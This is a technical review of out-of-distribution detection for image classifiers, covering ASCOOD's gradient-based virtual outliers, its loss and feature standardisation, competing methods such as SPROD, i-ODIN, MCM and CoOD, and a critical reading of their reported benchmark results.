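Only the last two edits use attributions. Attribution clearly helps on Waterbirds and probably helps on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, invariant shuffling beats random shuffling by 4.3 points at the best settings, but random shuffling does better when 20% of the pixels move. Attribution doesn't help on CIFAR-10, where random shuffling does slightly better than invariant shuffling.

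On CelebA, invariant shuffling beats random shuffling by 5.5 points, but Gaussian noise beats both. Regmi's main results use noise for CelebA and random shuffling for CIFAR-10, so the results for two of the seven datasets don't use pixel attribution.

The CelebA result also casts doubt on the idea that good outliers must lack the class feature. The classifier distinguishes grey hair from other hair, and moderate noise leaves both the hair and its average colour visible. Shuffling pixels within the hair also preserves their colours. Regmi suggests that noisy images make challenging outliers because they are made from ID images, which would explain why they are hard but not why they help detect bald men. An outlier can evidently be too similar to a training image, though. At a tenth of the best noise level, FPR95 on spurious OOD rose to 76.8%, well above the 56.0% of MSP with ordinary training.

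Noise works much less well on Waterbirds. Regmi attributes this to noise altering the background, which the outliers need to preserve to weaken the link between water and waterbirds. Noise changes every pixel, while shuffling 5% of them leaves the rest untouched. That explanation fits the finding that results get steadily worse as more pixels are shuffled, but it depends on preserving the background and does not require an accurate map of the bird.

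For Car and Aircraft, the ablations include neither random shuffling nor noise, so the share of the gain due to attribution is unknown. The earlier comparison of addition with subtraction shows that the sign of the gradient matters, especially on Car. The attributions therefore supply useful information there, but perhaps by giving a direction that raises the logit rather than by locating the features that define a car model.

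## Training the classifier to be uncertain on virtual outliers

ASCOOD trains on virtual outliers in the same way whichever edit produced them. Each training image keeps its label, and the target for its edited copy is the uniform distribution over the classes. The classifier therefore has to recognise a car in the original image and be uncertain about the edited copy. Regmi also rescales every image's feature vector to the same length, and argues that this keeps the two goals in balance.

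### The joint loss

For an image x with label y and its outlier x′, the loss is

L = CE(p, y) + λ · KL(U ‖ p′)

Here p and p′ are the softmax probabilities for x and x′. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. The weight λ scales the second term.

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) used almost the same loss with real outliers. Its second term was the cross-entropy between U and p′, which equals the KL divergence plus the constant log C and so has the same gradient. The paper suggests that the target could be the class frequencies when some classes are more common than others. ASCOOD always uses the uniform distribution, although the class frequencies would be the more natural guess for an image with no evidence for any class.

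Writing both terms with logits z and z′ gives

CE = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

KL = −log C − (1/C) Σ_j z′_j + log Σ_j exp(z′_j)

The derivative of log Σ_j exp(z_j) with respect to z_k is p_k, so the gradients are

∂CE/∂z_k = p_k − y_k

∂KL/∂z′_k = p′_k − 1/C

where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Training moves each logit against its gradient. The first term raises the correct logit until p_y reaches 1, and the second lowers the logit of any class with more than an equal share of the probability.

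*Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* states the gradient p′_k − 1/C, which is the gradient of KL(U ‖ p′), but its printed loss is KL(p′ ‖ U). The gradient of the printed loss is p′_k (log p′_k + H), where H = −Σ_j p′_j log p′_j. With two classes and an outlier at 90% confidence, this is 0.20 instead of 0.40. At 99%, it is 0.05 instead of 0.49, so the printed loss would barely correct the most confident outliers, which gradient addition is meant to produce. It is unclear which version the experiments used. The rest of this section uses the stated gradient.

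### When the outlier term dominates

Suppose there are two classes, λ is 1, and the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on both an image and its outlier. The gradients for that class are 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 from the classification term and 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 from the outlier term, so the outlier term pushes the class's score down four times as hard as the classification term pushes it up. If the probabilities are instead 0.7 on the image and 0.6 on the outlier, the gradients are −0.3 and +0.1, and the classification term is three times as strong.

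Regmi wants classification to dominate at least until the network has learned the classes, because ASCOOD relies on the network to make its outliers. Networks tend to become overconfident, which shrinks the classification gradient and enlarges the outlier gradient. At the start of training, when a classifier gives both classes 50%, these gradients are −0.5 and 0, so the outliers have no influence yet.

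The two gradients belong to different images, so they compete only through the weights that the images share. For the final-layer weights w_k of class k, the combined gradient is

(p_k − y_k) h + λ (p′_k − 1/C) h′

where h and h′ are the two feature vectors. If the vectors are perpendicular, a step that lowers the outlier's logit leaves the image's logit alone. If they are nearly equal, as one would expect when the edit is very small, the terms pull directly against each other. Lowering λ also changes the balance. At λ = 0.1, the value for Waterbirds, the pair −0.1 and +0.4 becomes −0.1 and +0.04.

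### Standardising the features

Regmi's other remedy for overconfidence is to standardise the features before the final layer:

h̃ = σ (h − μ_h) / σ_h

Here μ_h and σ_h are the mean and standard deviation of the m numbers in one image's feature vector, and σ is a constant the user chooses. For example, the vector (1, 2, 3, 6) has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2.16. With σ = 0.5, it becomes (−0.46, −0.23, 0, 0.69). Doubling the vector to (2, 4, 6, 12) gives the same result, so the network cannot raise its confidence by making the features larger.

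The length of h̃ follows from the definition of the standard deviation. The squared deviations from the mean add up to σ_h²(m − 1), so

‖h̃‖² = (σ²/σ_h²) · σ_h²(m − 1) = σ²(m − 1)

and ‖h̃‖ = σ√(m − 1). Regmi calls this an upper bound, but every image has exactly this length unless all its features are equal. For ResNet-18, with m = 512 and σ = 0.5, the length is about 11.3.

This is all the proof establishes. It does not show that a fixed length reduces overconfidence, or that less overconfidence gives a better balance between the gradients. These are hypotheses. The network can still become overconfident if the final-layer weights grow. With two classes, 99.9% confidence requires a logit gap of 6.9. When the features have length 11.3, the difference between the two classes' weight vectors needs a length of only 0.61 to produce that gap. Regmi could have tested the hypotheses directly by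 reporting p and p′ during training with and without standardisation, but did not.

Standardisation also discards the feature vector's original length, even though that length can help identify outliers. *T2FNorm* (2024), an earlier paper with Regmi as first author, normalises features during training but computes the OOD score from the unnormalised ones. It warns that simply adding normalisation to a network does not guarantee much better detection.

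### The training loop

ASCOOD repeats the following steps for every batch:

1. Pass the training images through the network.
2. Compute the gradient of each image's correct logit with respect to its pixels.
3. Use the gradient to make one outlier from each image.
4. Extract the features of the images and outliers, and standardise each feature vector.
5. Apply the final layer and softmax to get p and p′.
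6. Add the cross-entropy on the images to λ times the KL divergence on the outliers.
7. Update all the weights to reduce this total.

Random shuffling and Gaussian noise do not need step 2. On Waterbirds, α also falls as training proceeds. For the spurious and fine-grained datasets, Regmi starts from a network pre-trained on ImageNet and uses an initial learning rate of 0.01. Regmi selects the final model by its accuracy on validation images. With the extra passes through the network, training probably takes two to three times as much computation as usual.

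It is unclear why this loop works with noise. Hendrycks and colleagues tried noisy images as outliers and found that the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before. In Regmi's experiments on CIFAR-10, training on noisy images gave an FPR95 of 8.6%, compared with 63.2% for an ordinary classifier using the same scoring method, SCALE. The noise level, the training schedule and standardisation could each explain why the two papers' results differ, but neither paper tests them separately.

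### Standardised, L2-normalised and raw features

L2 normalisation divides each feature vector by its length to give it length 1. Regmi compared it with standardised and raw features, and compared the KL loss with an energy loss like that of VOS. The table gives FPR95 in percent, first for unseen classes and then for conventional OOD. Regmi describes this metric as counting ID images mistaken for OOD rather than the reverse, but lower is better either way.

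| Uncertainty loss | Features | Aircraft | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | Raw | 55.21 / 6.84 | 54.89 / 14.32 |
| KL | L2-normalised | 54.30 / 2.58 | 51.86 / 9.55 |
| KL | Standardised | 47.94 / 0.55 | 40.76 / 4.28 |
| Energy | Raw | 72.57 / 3.21 | 54.15 / 6.98 |
| Energy | L2-normalised | 57.56 / 40.50 | 61.80 / 7.16 |
| Energy | Standardised | 58.70 / 84.63 | 58.84 / 3.07 |

With the KL loss, standardised features do best in every column. On Car, they lower FPR95 on unseen models by 11 points compared with L2 normalisation and 14 compared with raw features, well beyond the spread between runs. The benefit on Aircraft is uncertain, because the gains of 6 and 7 points are about as large as the spread, and AUROC on unseen aircraft rises only from 88.73% with raw features to 89.75% with standardised ones. On CIFAR-100 with invariant shuffling, average FPR95 is 29.90% with standardisation and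 40.81% with L2 normalisation.

In the text, Regmi reports that standardisation gives an improvement of 19% on Aircraft and 31% on Car. Calculated from the error rates in the table, the improvements are 12% and 21% over L2 normalisation, and 13% and 26% over raw features. The closest match to the reported figures is the improvement from switching from energy to KL with standardised features, which is 18% on Aircraft and 31% on Car.

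The comparison with L2 normalisation also changes two things at once: the length of the feature vectors and whether their mean is subtracted. ResNet-50, the network for Aircraft and Car, has 2,048 features, so its standardised vectors have length 22.6 instead of 1. Subtracting the mean may help too, because raw ResNet features are never negative. The angle between two L2-normalised vectors therefore cannot exceed 90 degrees, while standardised vectors can point in opposite directions. Multiplying the L2-normalised vectors by 22.6 would show how much of the gain comes from length alone.

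### KL against energy

Whether KL outperforms energy depends on the features. On Car with raw features, the two losses do equally well on unseen car models, but energy has half KL's error on conventional OOD. With standardised features, KL is 18 points better on unseen car models. The worst result comes from energy with standardised features on Aircraft, where the FPR95 on conventional OOD is 84.63% and the AUROC is 53.51%, close to chance.

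This may be because energy depends on the absolute size of the logits, which the network can no longer change by lengthening or shortening the features. The scoring method may also have put energy at a disadvantage. By default, Regmi scores Aircraft with NNGuide and Car with Relation, both of which compare an image with the training images instead of relying on its energy alone.

In the supplementary ImageNet-100 results of *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, the KL loss does slightly better than the energy loss on conventional OOD images, with an average FPR95 of 23.1% against 25.0%. The energy loss does better on SSB-hard, with an AUROC of 83.9% against 81.7%. ASCOOD therefore narrowly beats Dream-OOD's 83.3% on SSB-hard with the energy loss, but falls below it with the KL loss, which Regmi presents as the main method.

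### Choosing λ and σ

The table gives FPR95 and AUROC in percent on unseen classes for three values of λ.

| λ | Aircraft | Car |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53.56 / 88.22 | 45.46 / 90.89 |
| 1 | 47.94 / 89.75 | 40.76 / 91.86 |
| 10 | 58.10 / 78.79 | 99.99 / 50.00 |

The choice of λ matters only moderately between 0.1 and 1. At λ = 10, the AUROC on Car is exactly 50% in every run, no better than chance, and it is just as bad for conventional outliers, so the detector must have given nearly all images the same score.

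The loss may explain how this could happen. If a classifier with 150 classes cannot tell the images from their outliers, then at λ = 1 its loss is about 4.5 when it is 99% confident about both, and about 5.0 when it gives every class equal probability. At λ = 10, the loss for being confident rises to about 45, while the loss for equal probabilities stays at 5.0. Giving every class equal probability on every input therefore becomes an easy way to avoid most of the loss. It is still not the best solution, because giving the correct class about 10% and the others 0.6% each would reduce the loss to 3.1, but training may not find that solution.

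Regmi reports 94.00% accuracy on Car at λ = 10, which is hard to reconcile with identical responses to every image. All six accuracies in the λ comparison, and their standard deviations, match those in a separate test of how many gradient entries to keep, so they were probably copied by mistake. Regmi's conclusion that values of λ with better accuracy also give better detection relies on these accuracies.

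The best λ also varies between datasets. Regmi used 0.1 for Waterbirds, 5 for CIFAR-100 and 1 for the other five datasets, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for all their image experiments.

Regmi uses σ = 0.5 on every dataset, but the results are very sensitive to σ. The table gives FPR95 in percent on spurious OOD images, with outliers made by gradient addition.

| σ | Feature length | Waterbirds | CelebA |
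|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 34.01 ± 0.70 | 66.16 ± 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 11.3 | 11.37 ± 0.42 | 46.61 ± 0.63 |
| 2.5 | 56.5 | 51.75 ± 31.35 | 61.08 ± 12.02 |

On Waterbirds, reducing σ from 0.5 to 0.1 triples the error. Increasing it to 2.5 raises the error to about 52% on average, with such a wide spread that some runs must have done far worse than others. Faster learning may explain part of this effect. A step in the final-layer weights changes an image's logit in proportion to ‖h̃‖², so at the same learning rate, raising σ from 0.5 to 2.5 makes each change 25 times as large. A lower learning rate might therefore reduce the error at the larger σ. These results also make the comparison with L2 normalisation harder to interpret, because changing the length alone can change the error several-fold.

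### Accuracy on the known classes

*Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) used a similar KL term before outlier exposure did, and warned that training for uncertainty could make a classifier worse at its ordinary task. Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ so that the effect on accuracy was negligible. ASCOOD also largely avoids the problem, as these accuracies (in percent) show.

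| Dataset | Ordinary training | ASCOOD |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 93.72 | 93.59 |
| CelebA | 96.72 | 96.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.06 | 94.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.25 | 76.63 |
| ImageNet-100 | 87.33 | 87.27 |
| Car | 92.73 | 94.20 |
| Aircraft | 87.85 | 89.61 |

Accuracy falls most on CIFAR-100, by 0.6 points, where λ is also largest. On Car and Aircraft, it rises by 1.5 and 1.8 points. The outliers may encourage the network to learn finer details, as Regmi proposes, but standardisation could also be responsible. On Car, training with subtracted attributions still achieved more than half of the gain. On Aircraft, accuracy with subtracted attributions was slightly lower than with ordinary training, so the improvement there seems to depend on the kind of outlier. Regmi does not report accuracies for standardised features without outliers, which would settle the question.

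## Detecting hard cases without synthetic outliers

Several methods try to detect hard cases without training on any outliers. They change how much weight each training image gets, how a detector measures an image's distance from the known classes, or which network supplies the features.

### Breaking the link between label and background

Zhang and Ranganath call an incidental feature such as the background a "nuisance", z. In their 2023 paper they train the classifier as if the nuisance and the label y were independent. To simulate this, each training image gets the weight

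w = p(y) / p(y | z)

Suppose the two bird classes are equally common and 90% of birds have the usual background. A waterbird on water then gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and a waterbird on land gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. Each class now has as much total weight on water as on land, so the background no longer predicts the label.

Reweighting alone is unlikely to be enough, since Ming and colleagues' detector accepted about 60% of the empty scenes even at a correlation of 0.5. Zhang and Ranganath therefore add a second requirement. In the reweighted data, the features φ(x) must be independent of the nuisance, both overall and within each class. They use an existing algorithm, nuisance-randomised distillation (NuRD), whose loss is in outline

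L = E_w[ CE ] + λ · I([φ(x), y]; z)

The first term is the weighted classification loss. The second is the mutual information between the nuisance and the features and label taken jointly. A separate network estimates this mutual information during training.

Both output scores and feature scores detected spurious OOD images substantially better with this classifier than with an ordinary one. Detection also improved where invariance training had not helped.

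The method requires that the nuisance be known and that every training image be labeled with its value, such as "water" or "land". Every combination of label and nuisance must also occur in training, because no weight can replace missing photographs of waterbirds on land. Rare combinations make training noisy. Under the usual formula, the weights above reduce the effective sample size to about 36% of the dataset's real size, and to 4% at a correlation of 99%.

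Like invariance training, the method uses only images that contain a bird, so it does not guarantee a low score for an empty lake. It also does not address fine-grained OOD.

### SPROD: several prototypes for each class

SPROD, the method that Zohrabi and colleagues propose, allows for groups such as "waterbirds on land" without any labels for them. It takes features from a pre-trained network, scales each vector to length 1, and then works in three stages:

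1. Average the features of each class to get one prototype per class.
2. Assign every training image to its nearest prototype. Within each class, average the correctly assigned images separately from the misassigned ones, with one group for each wrong class.
3. Move every image to the nearest of its own class's group prototypes, and recompute the averages.

The score is the negative distance from an image to the nearest prototype. Stage 2 relies on the idea that a misassigned image probably shares a spurious feature with the class it resembles.

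This example uses two features, shape and background, and ignores the scaling. Nine waterbirds on water lie at (1, 2) and one on land lies at (1, −2). Nine landbirds on land lie at (−1, −2) and one on water lies at (−1, 2). The first waterbird prototype is (1, 1.6). The waterbird on land is 3.6 from this prototype but only 2.04 from the landbird prototype, so SPROD puts it in a separate group with its own prototype at (1, −2).

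This refinement reduces the distance from an empty lake at (0, 2) to the nearest prototype only slightly, from 1.08 to 1.00, but reduces the rare birds' distance from 2.04 to zero. Before refinement, a threshold loose enough to accept the rare birds also accepted the lake. In this example, SPROD works mainly by giving unusual known images a nearby prototype, which permits a stricter threshold.

Zohrabi and colleagues tested SPROD on five spurious-OOD benchmarks, using a ResNet-50. In UrbanCars, urban and country cars tend to appear with particular backgrounds and objects, and the OOD images show these surroundings without a car. Animals MetaCoCo has 24 known animal classes and two unseen ones, all photographed in the same eight kinds of setting. Sp-ImageNet100 is the benchmark with the bird feeders. The table gives FPR95 and AUROC in percent. The middle column shows the best result on each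 measure among the eleven existing scores, so its entries come from different methods.

| Benchmark | Best existing score | SPROD |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4.8 / 98.6 | 4.7 / 98.8 |
| CelebA | 94.4 / 57.8 | 93.7 / 61.6 |
| UrbanCars | 39.0 / 91.8 | 19.0 / 97.4 |
| Animals MetaCoCo | 79.9 / 81.9 | 70.1 / 82.1 |
| Sp-ImageNet100 | 52.6 / 85.2 | 58.0 / 85.3 |

SPROD's advantage is its consistency across datasets. Its average FPR95 is 49.1%, against 58.4% for KNN, the next best method overall. Compared with the best rival on each dataset, though, SPROD is clearly ahead only on UrbanCars. On Waterbirds, KNN already nearly solves the task with the same features. On Animals MetaCoCo, SPROD's 10-point gain is smaller than the spread between runs. On CelebA, SPROD still accepts almost all the bald men.

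When Zohrabi and colleagues converted SPROD's distances into softmax probabilities, detection became much worse, especially on the two-class datasets. The prototypes help only if the score uses the distance itself. SPROD might also have trouble with mislabelled images, because with 100 classes, each class can have up to 100 prototypes, and some of them may be computed from a single mislabelled image.

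### i-ODIN: nudging fewer pixels

Whereas ODIN nudges every pixel value, Regmi's variant, i-ODIN (invariant-ODIN), nudges only the most influential ones:

x̃ = x − ε · sign(−∇_x log S(x; T)) ⊙ M

The mask M is 1 for the entries with the largest gradients and 0 elsewhere. Like ASCOOD, i-ODIN assumes that those entries lie on the object, but it needs no retraining.

i-ODIN cuts FPR95 by 25 points with CIFAR-10 as the known data and Tiny ImageNet as the outliers. For comparison, the supplement to *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* also lists two simpler scores for the same test.

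| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 75.38 | 83.55 |
| i-ODIN | 50.20 | 88.96 |
| Softmax with a temperature | 46.11 | 89.00 |
| MSP | 43.27 | 88.87 |

MSP, the oldest baseline, has a lower FPR95 than i-ODIN and almost the same AUROC. This is probably because ODIN's nudge hurts detection on this test and i-ODIN removes most of the nudge. Regmi found that changing only the most influential colour value worked best on every benchmark. A CIFAR image has 3,072 such values, so i-ODIN is close to ODIN with no nudge.

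The gains elsewhere were smaller. On outliers similar to the known classes, average FPR95 fell from 57.9% to 55.3% with CIFAR-100 as the known data and from 72.5% to 67.5% with all of ImageNet. It hardly changed on dissimilar outliers with 200 ImageNet classes as the known data.

ODIN most needs improvement on spurious OOD images. In Regmi's tests on Waterbirds and CelebA, it accepted every spurious outlier as in-distribution at the standard threshold. The direct comparison of ODIN with i-ODIN covers only CIFAR and ImageNet, so it does not show whether i-ODIN performs better on Waterbirds or CelebA.

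### Scoring an image against class names

A vision-language model such as CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. A detector can use it without any training images. It encodes a phrase such as "a photo of a waterbird" for each class and compares the image with every phrase. The standard score is maximum concept matching (MCM), which Sekeh and Wisell (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models*, write as

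S(x) = max_i exp(s_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ)

Here s_i is the cosine similarity between the image and the text for class i, and τ is a temperature. MCM is MSP with similarities in place of logits. Like MSP, it depends only on how much these values differ between classes, so an image that matches every class name poorly can still get a high score.

MCM does well on Waterbirds. Zohrabi and colleagues cite an AUROC of 98.4% for it and 98.6% for CMA, another text-based detector, while SPROD reached 99.0% without text. A different evaluation of MCM on Waterbirds gave only 90.3%, so the result depends on the set-up. Zohrabi and colleagues also point out that these text-based detectors do not use the training images, so the correlation between birds and backgrounds in those images cannot affect them. A good result therefore shows that CLIP's general features distinguish birds from scenery, but not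 that the detector is robust to a biased training set. CLIP may also have learned correlations from the web.

Fine-grained OOD is much harder for these detectors. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection (CUB). Half of the species in each broader group of birds were known. The other half served as outliers, along with species that belonged to no group. MCM had an FPR95 of 73.0% on this test, compared with 37.6% on conventional outliers for ImageNet.

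Negative labels, which are words for things outside the known classes, did not help on the bird images in CUB. CSP, a detector that uses these labels, lowered FPR95 to 22.3% on ImageNet, but its FPR95 on CUB was 83.5%. A larger version of CLIP did not help either, leaving MCM's FPR95 on CUB at 74.9%. Tuning the text prompts on a few images from each known class lowered FPR95 on CUB to 64.6% at best.

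### The theorem on hard outliers

Sekeh and Wisell's paper contains a theorem titled "Hard OOD cannot be reliably rejected". It concerns a simpler form of MCM that skips the softmax and uses the highest cosine similarity between an image and any class text. Let m be the average of this score over ID images. A set of outliers is "η-hard" if its average score is at least m − η. For any threshold ℓ below m − η, the theorem states that

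share of outliers accepted ≥ (m − η − ℓ) / (1 − ℓ)

share of ID images accepted ≥ (m − ℓ) / (1 − ℓ)

Both bounds hold because a cosine cannot exceed 1. If a share q of the images scores at least ℓ, the average score over all the images is at most q + (1 − q)ℓ, and solving for q gives the bounds. With m = 0.9, η = 0.02 and ℓ = 0.8, the detector must accept at least 40% of the outliers and at least 50% of the ID images.

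The theorem's bounds are weak because it assumes nothing about the shape of the score distributions. Sekeh and Wisell note that pre-trained CLIP keeps image and text vectors apart, so its similarities are low. With m = 0.3 and ℓ = 0.25, the guaranteed shares are only 4% and 7%. Even with m = 0.9, guaranteeing that 95% of ID images are accepted requires ℓ = −1, which accepts every image.

The restriction to thresholds below m − η matters more. Suppose all ID images score between 0.300 and 0.302 and all outliers between 0.290 and 0.292. The averages differ by 0.01, so the outliers are hard for η = 0.01, yet a threshold of 0.295 separates the two groups perfectly. The theorem doesn't apply to that threshold because it lies above m − η = 0.291. The result shows that close averages cannot guarantee good detection, which is a weaker claim than the one in its title.

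AUROC has a firmer limit when outliers score higher than ID images on average. If d is the difference between the average scores and ν is the sum of the two score variances, AUROC is at most ν / (ν + d²). For example, if d and both standard deviations are 0.02, AUROC is at most 67%.

Sekeh and Wisell also show which outliers tend to be hard. If ID images have an average similarity of 1 − δ to their own class text and 1 − σ to the outlier images, the outliers' average score is at least

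1 − (√δ + √σ)²

When δ and σ are both 0.05, the bound is 0.8. Unseen aircraft that closely resemble known ones would have a small σ, so they would score highly once a model had learned to match the known aircraft closely to their names. When δ is 0.7, as might happen in CLIP before adaptation, the bound is negative, so it is useless. The main text reports no experiments, so it does not show how often real outliers meet these conditions.

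### CoOD: checking the parts of an object

The theorem applies to a score for the whole image, and a detector that examines parts separately can escape it. Component-based OOD detection (CoOD), the method in Liu and colleagues' paper, does this without retraining CLIP:

1. A language model lists about four to six visible parts for each class, such as beak, head, wings and tail.
2. Class activation maps locate the object and its parts. CoOD enlarges the object and, for each part, blurs everything else.
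3. CLIP compares each isolated part with the text for that part.
4. A second score checks whether the parts are arranged as in known images, by matching points on them to points in a sample of 1% of the training images.

The first score, for part shifts, is

CSS(x) = max_y P(y | x) · average over parts p of P(p | x_yp)

where x_yp is the image with only part p of class y left sharp. An image scores highly if it matches a class as a whole and its parts match too. CoOD adds the arrangement score with a weight α. The table gives FPR95 and AUROC in percent, with the same CLIP model throughout. The fast version skips the search for parts and compares the whole image with the part names.

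| Method | ImageNet, conventional OOD | CUB, unseen birds |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 37.6 / 90.2 | 73.0 / 75.4 |
| CSP | 22.3 / 95.7 | 83.5 / 76.5 |
| CoOD, fast version | 17.9 / 95.4 | 31.7 / 92.1 |
| CoOD | 18.6 / 96.2 | 22.7 / 95.2 |

The explanation for the 50-point improvement over MCM on CUB is incomplete. The fast version achieves more than four-fifths of it without locating any parts, so most of the gain cannot come from isolating a wing or a beak. In an ablation that used CUB's own part annotations, one part per bird lowered FPR95 from 73.0% to 18.7%, and four parts lowered it to 15.8%.

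It is also unclear why part names should help detect an unfamiliar species. In the published list for ImageNet, the goldfinch, junco, robin and indigo bunting all have the same four parts. If the texts for CUB are equally generic, an unseen songbird would have every part listed for a known one. Gains are more modest on ImageNet outliers chosen to be difficult, with FPR95 falling from 79.6% to 65.8% on NINCO and from 81.0% to 51.4% on ImageNet-OOD.

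The arrangement score matters for detecting objects whose familiar parts are in the wrong places. Liu and colleagues generated pictures of such objects, such as a cup with its handle inside. On these pictures, MCM's AUROC was 54.5%, close to chance, and CoOD's was 94.2%.

None of these tests uses spurious OOD images. Blurring the background should help with them, but the part lists sometimes include the background. The four parts of "drilling platform" are sea, tower, supports and deck, so an image of empty sea would match one of them. The full method is also slow, processing at most about 1.5 images per second, compared with 89 for MCM and 85 for the fast version.

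### What each method requires

| Method | Retraining | Information beyond images and class labels | Pre-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance reweighting | Yes | Nuisance value for every training image | Optional |
| SPROD | No | None | General image features |
| i-ODIN | No | Some outliers, to tune its settings | Optional |
| MCM | No | Descriptive class names | CLIP or similar |
| CoOD | No | Class names and part lists | CLIP and a language model |

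A user who knows the nuisance and has labels for it can try reweighting. SPROD suits the more common case in which nobody has labeled the backgrounds, if a general-purpose network represents the images well. MCM and CoOD depend on CLIP having learned to associate the class names with images. It has probably learned "indigo bunting", but it would not have learned a factory's internal part number. CLIP's training data may also have included the "unseen" birds.

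These methods cannot be ranked by their reported results, because the studies use different networks, known classes and outliers. Even the same baseline performs very differently across studies. Regmi, who fine-tunes the network, reports an FPR95 of 60.4% for MSP on spurious OOD for Waterbirds, while Zohrabi and colleagues, who do not fine-tune it, report 87.9%. The figures are 56.0% and 98.7% on CelebA, where the two studies also use different hair colours as classes. SPROD's 4.7% on Waterbirds therefore does not show that it is better than ASCOOD, which reached 11.4% under Regmi's conditions. CoOD's results on CUB likewise cannot be compared with error rates on Aircraft or Car.

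## How reliably the detectors flag hard cases

ASCOOD has the lowest FPR95 on all four hard benchmarks in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, which compares it with about 30 other methods. Its lead ranges from 20 points on Waterbirds to about one point on Car. The table shows results in percent for ASCOOD and the best other method on each measure. The first two datasets are tested with spurious outliers and the others with unseen classes.

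| Benchmark | FPR95, ASCOOD | FPR95, best rival | AUROC, ASCOOD | AUROC, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 11.37 ± 0.42 | 31.71 ± 0.68 (Relation) | 97.48 ± 0.10 | 92.63 ± 1.14 (outlier exposure) |
| CelebA | 42.62 ± 0.76 | 50.38 ± 4.98 (CIDER) | 86.50 ± 0.89 | 85.35 ± 0.92 (CIDER) |
| Car | 40.76 ± 1.13 | 42.04 ± 0.74 (MixOE) | 91.86 ± 0.20 | 90.19 ± 0.23 (MixOE) |
| Aircraft | 47.94 ± 5.38 | 50.81 ± 5.85 (GEN) | 89.75 ± 1.01 | 86.80 ± 0.44 (RMDS) |

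ASCOOD's lead is decisive on both FPR95 and AUROC only for Waterbirds. On CelebA, its 8-point lead in FPR95 is less than twice CIDER's spread, and the AUROC ranges overlap. On Car and Aircraft, the FPR95 ranges overlap but the AUROC ranges do not, so ASCOOD probably ranks unseen cars and aircraft better, by 2 to 3 AUROC points.

Three of these competing methods require no retraining. Relation compares an image's features with those of the training images, GEN measures how evenly the softmax probabilities are spread, and RMDS takes an image's distance to the nearest class and subtracts its distance to the training data as a whole. On Aircraft, a user could therefore apply GEN to an existing classifier and get within 3 points of ASCOOD's FPR95.

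The comparison with outlier exposure and MixOE depends on which real images were used as outliers. Regmi used photographs of cars for Waterbirds and CelebA, and scenes from the SUN collection for Aircraft and Car. Cars are an odd choice for Waterbirds, where a bird classifier has to reject images such as an empty lake, and landscape photographs would have provided a stronger baseline. Even with cars, outlier exposure reached an FPR95 of 33.26% on Waterbirds, close to Relation, but its FPR95 on CelebA was 100%.

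On Waterbirds, ASCOOD also detects spurious OOD images (empty scenes with familiar backgrounds) almost as well as conventional ones (unrelated images). Its FPR95 is 11.4% on the empty scenes and 10.0% on the unrelated images, compared with 60.4% and 50.9% for an ordinary classifier with MSP. The small gap is better evidence that the training weakened the link between water and waterbirds than the low error rates alone, which could have come from a general improvement in detection.

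On Car, however, ASCOOD is far from the best method for detecting conventional OOD images. Its FPR95 is 4.28%, compared with 0.05% for outlier exposure and 0.43% for CIDER, though CIDER fails to flag almost 90% of unseen car models.

### How much comes from training and how much from the score

ASCOOD is a way of training a classifier, so it still needs a score to decide whether an image is out-of-distribution. The results in the table above depend on both the training and the score, which is ODIN on Waterbirds and CelebA, Relation on Car and NNGuide on Aircraft. NNGuide adjusts an image's energy score according to how closely its features match those of training images. The supplement to *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* also reports ASCOOD with plain MSP, which allows the effect of the training to be separated from that of the score. These are FPR95 values in percent.

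| Benchmark | Ordinary training, MSP | ASCOOD, MSP | Ordinary training, chosen score | ASCOOD, chosen score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.41 | 24.11 | 100.00 | 11.37 |
| CelebA | 56.00 | 49.56 | 100.00 | 42.62 |
| Car | 58.17 | 51.37 | 56.25 | 40.76 |
| Aircraft | 63.79 | 52.97 | 52.23 | 47.94 |

With MSP as the detection score throughout, the new training lowers FPR95 by 36 points on Waterbirds but only 6 to 11 points elsewhere. On CelebA, AUROC rises only slightly, from 82.53% to 83.30%.

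With MSP, ASCOOD would no longer have the lowest FPR95 on every benchmark. It would still lead on Waterbirds and roughly tie with CIDER on CelebA. On Car, it would do worse than MixOE (42.04%) and ReAct (45.46%), a score that caps unusually large feature values. On Aircraft, several scores applied to an ordinary classifier, including GEN and the energy score, would be slightly ahead.

The gains from ASCOOD's training and from the choice of score depend on each other. On Aircraft, switching an ordinary classifier from MSP to NNGuide adds 11.6 points, and ASCOOD's training then adds only 4.3, which is within the spread. If the training comes first, it appears to add 10.8 points and the switch to NNGuide 5.0. On Car, Relation adds 2 points with an ordinary classifier and almost 11 with ASCOOD's, so the training seems to produce features that suit this score.

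ODIN is the most extreme case. With ordinary training, it has a 100% error rate at the standard threshold on both spurious benchmarks, yet ASCOOD gets its best results on them when it uses ODIN. i-ODIN avoids this failure, but its error rate on Waterbirds was 60.38% in Regmi's 2024 results, almost the same as MSP's.

### Settings chosen for each dataset

ASCOOD's results come from a different recipe on almost every dataset. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* lists the final choices in its supplement:

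| Dataset | How ASCOOD makes outliers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Gradient addition, α from 300 to 30 | ODIN |
| CelebA | Gaussian noise | ODIN |
| Car | Gradient addition, α = 0.1 | Relation |
| Aircraft | Gradient addition, α = 0.1 | NNGuide |
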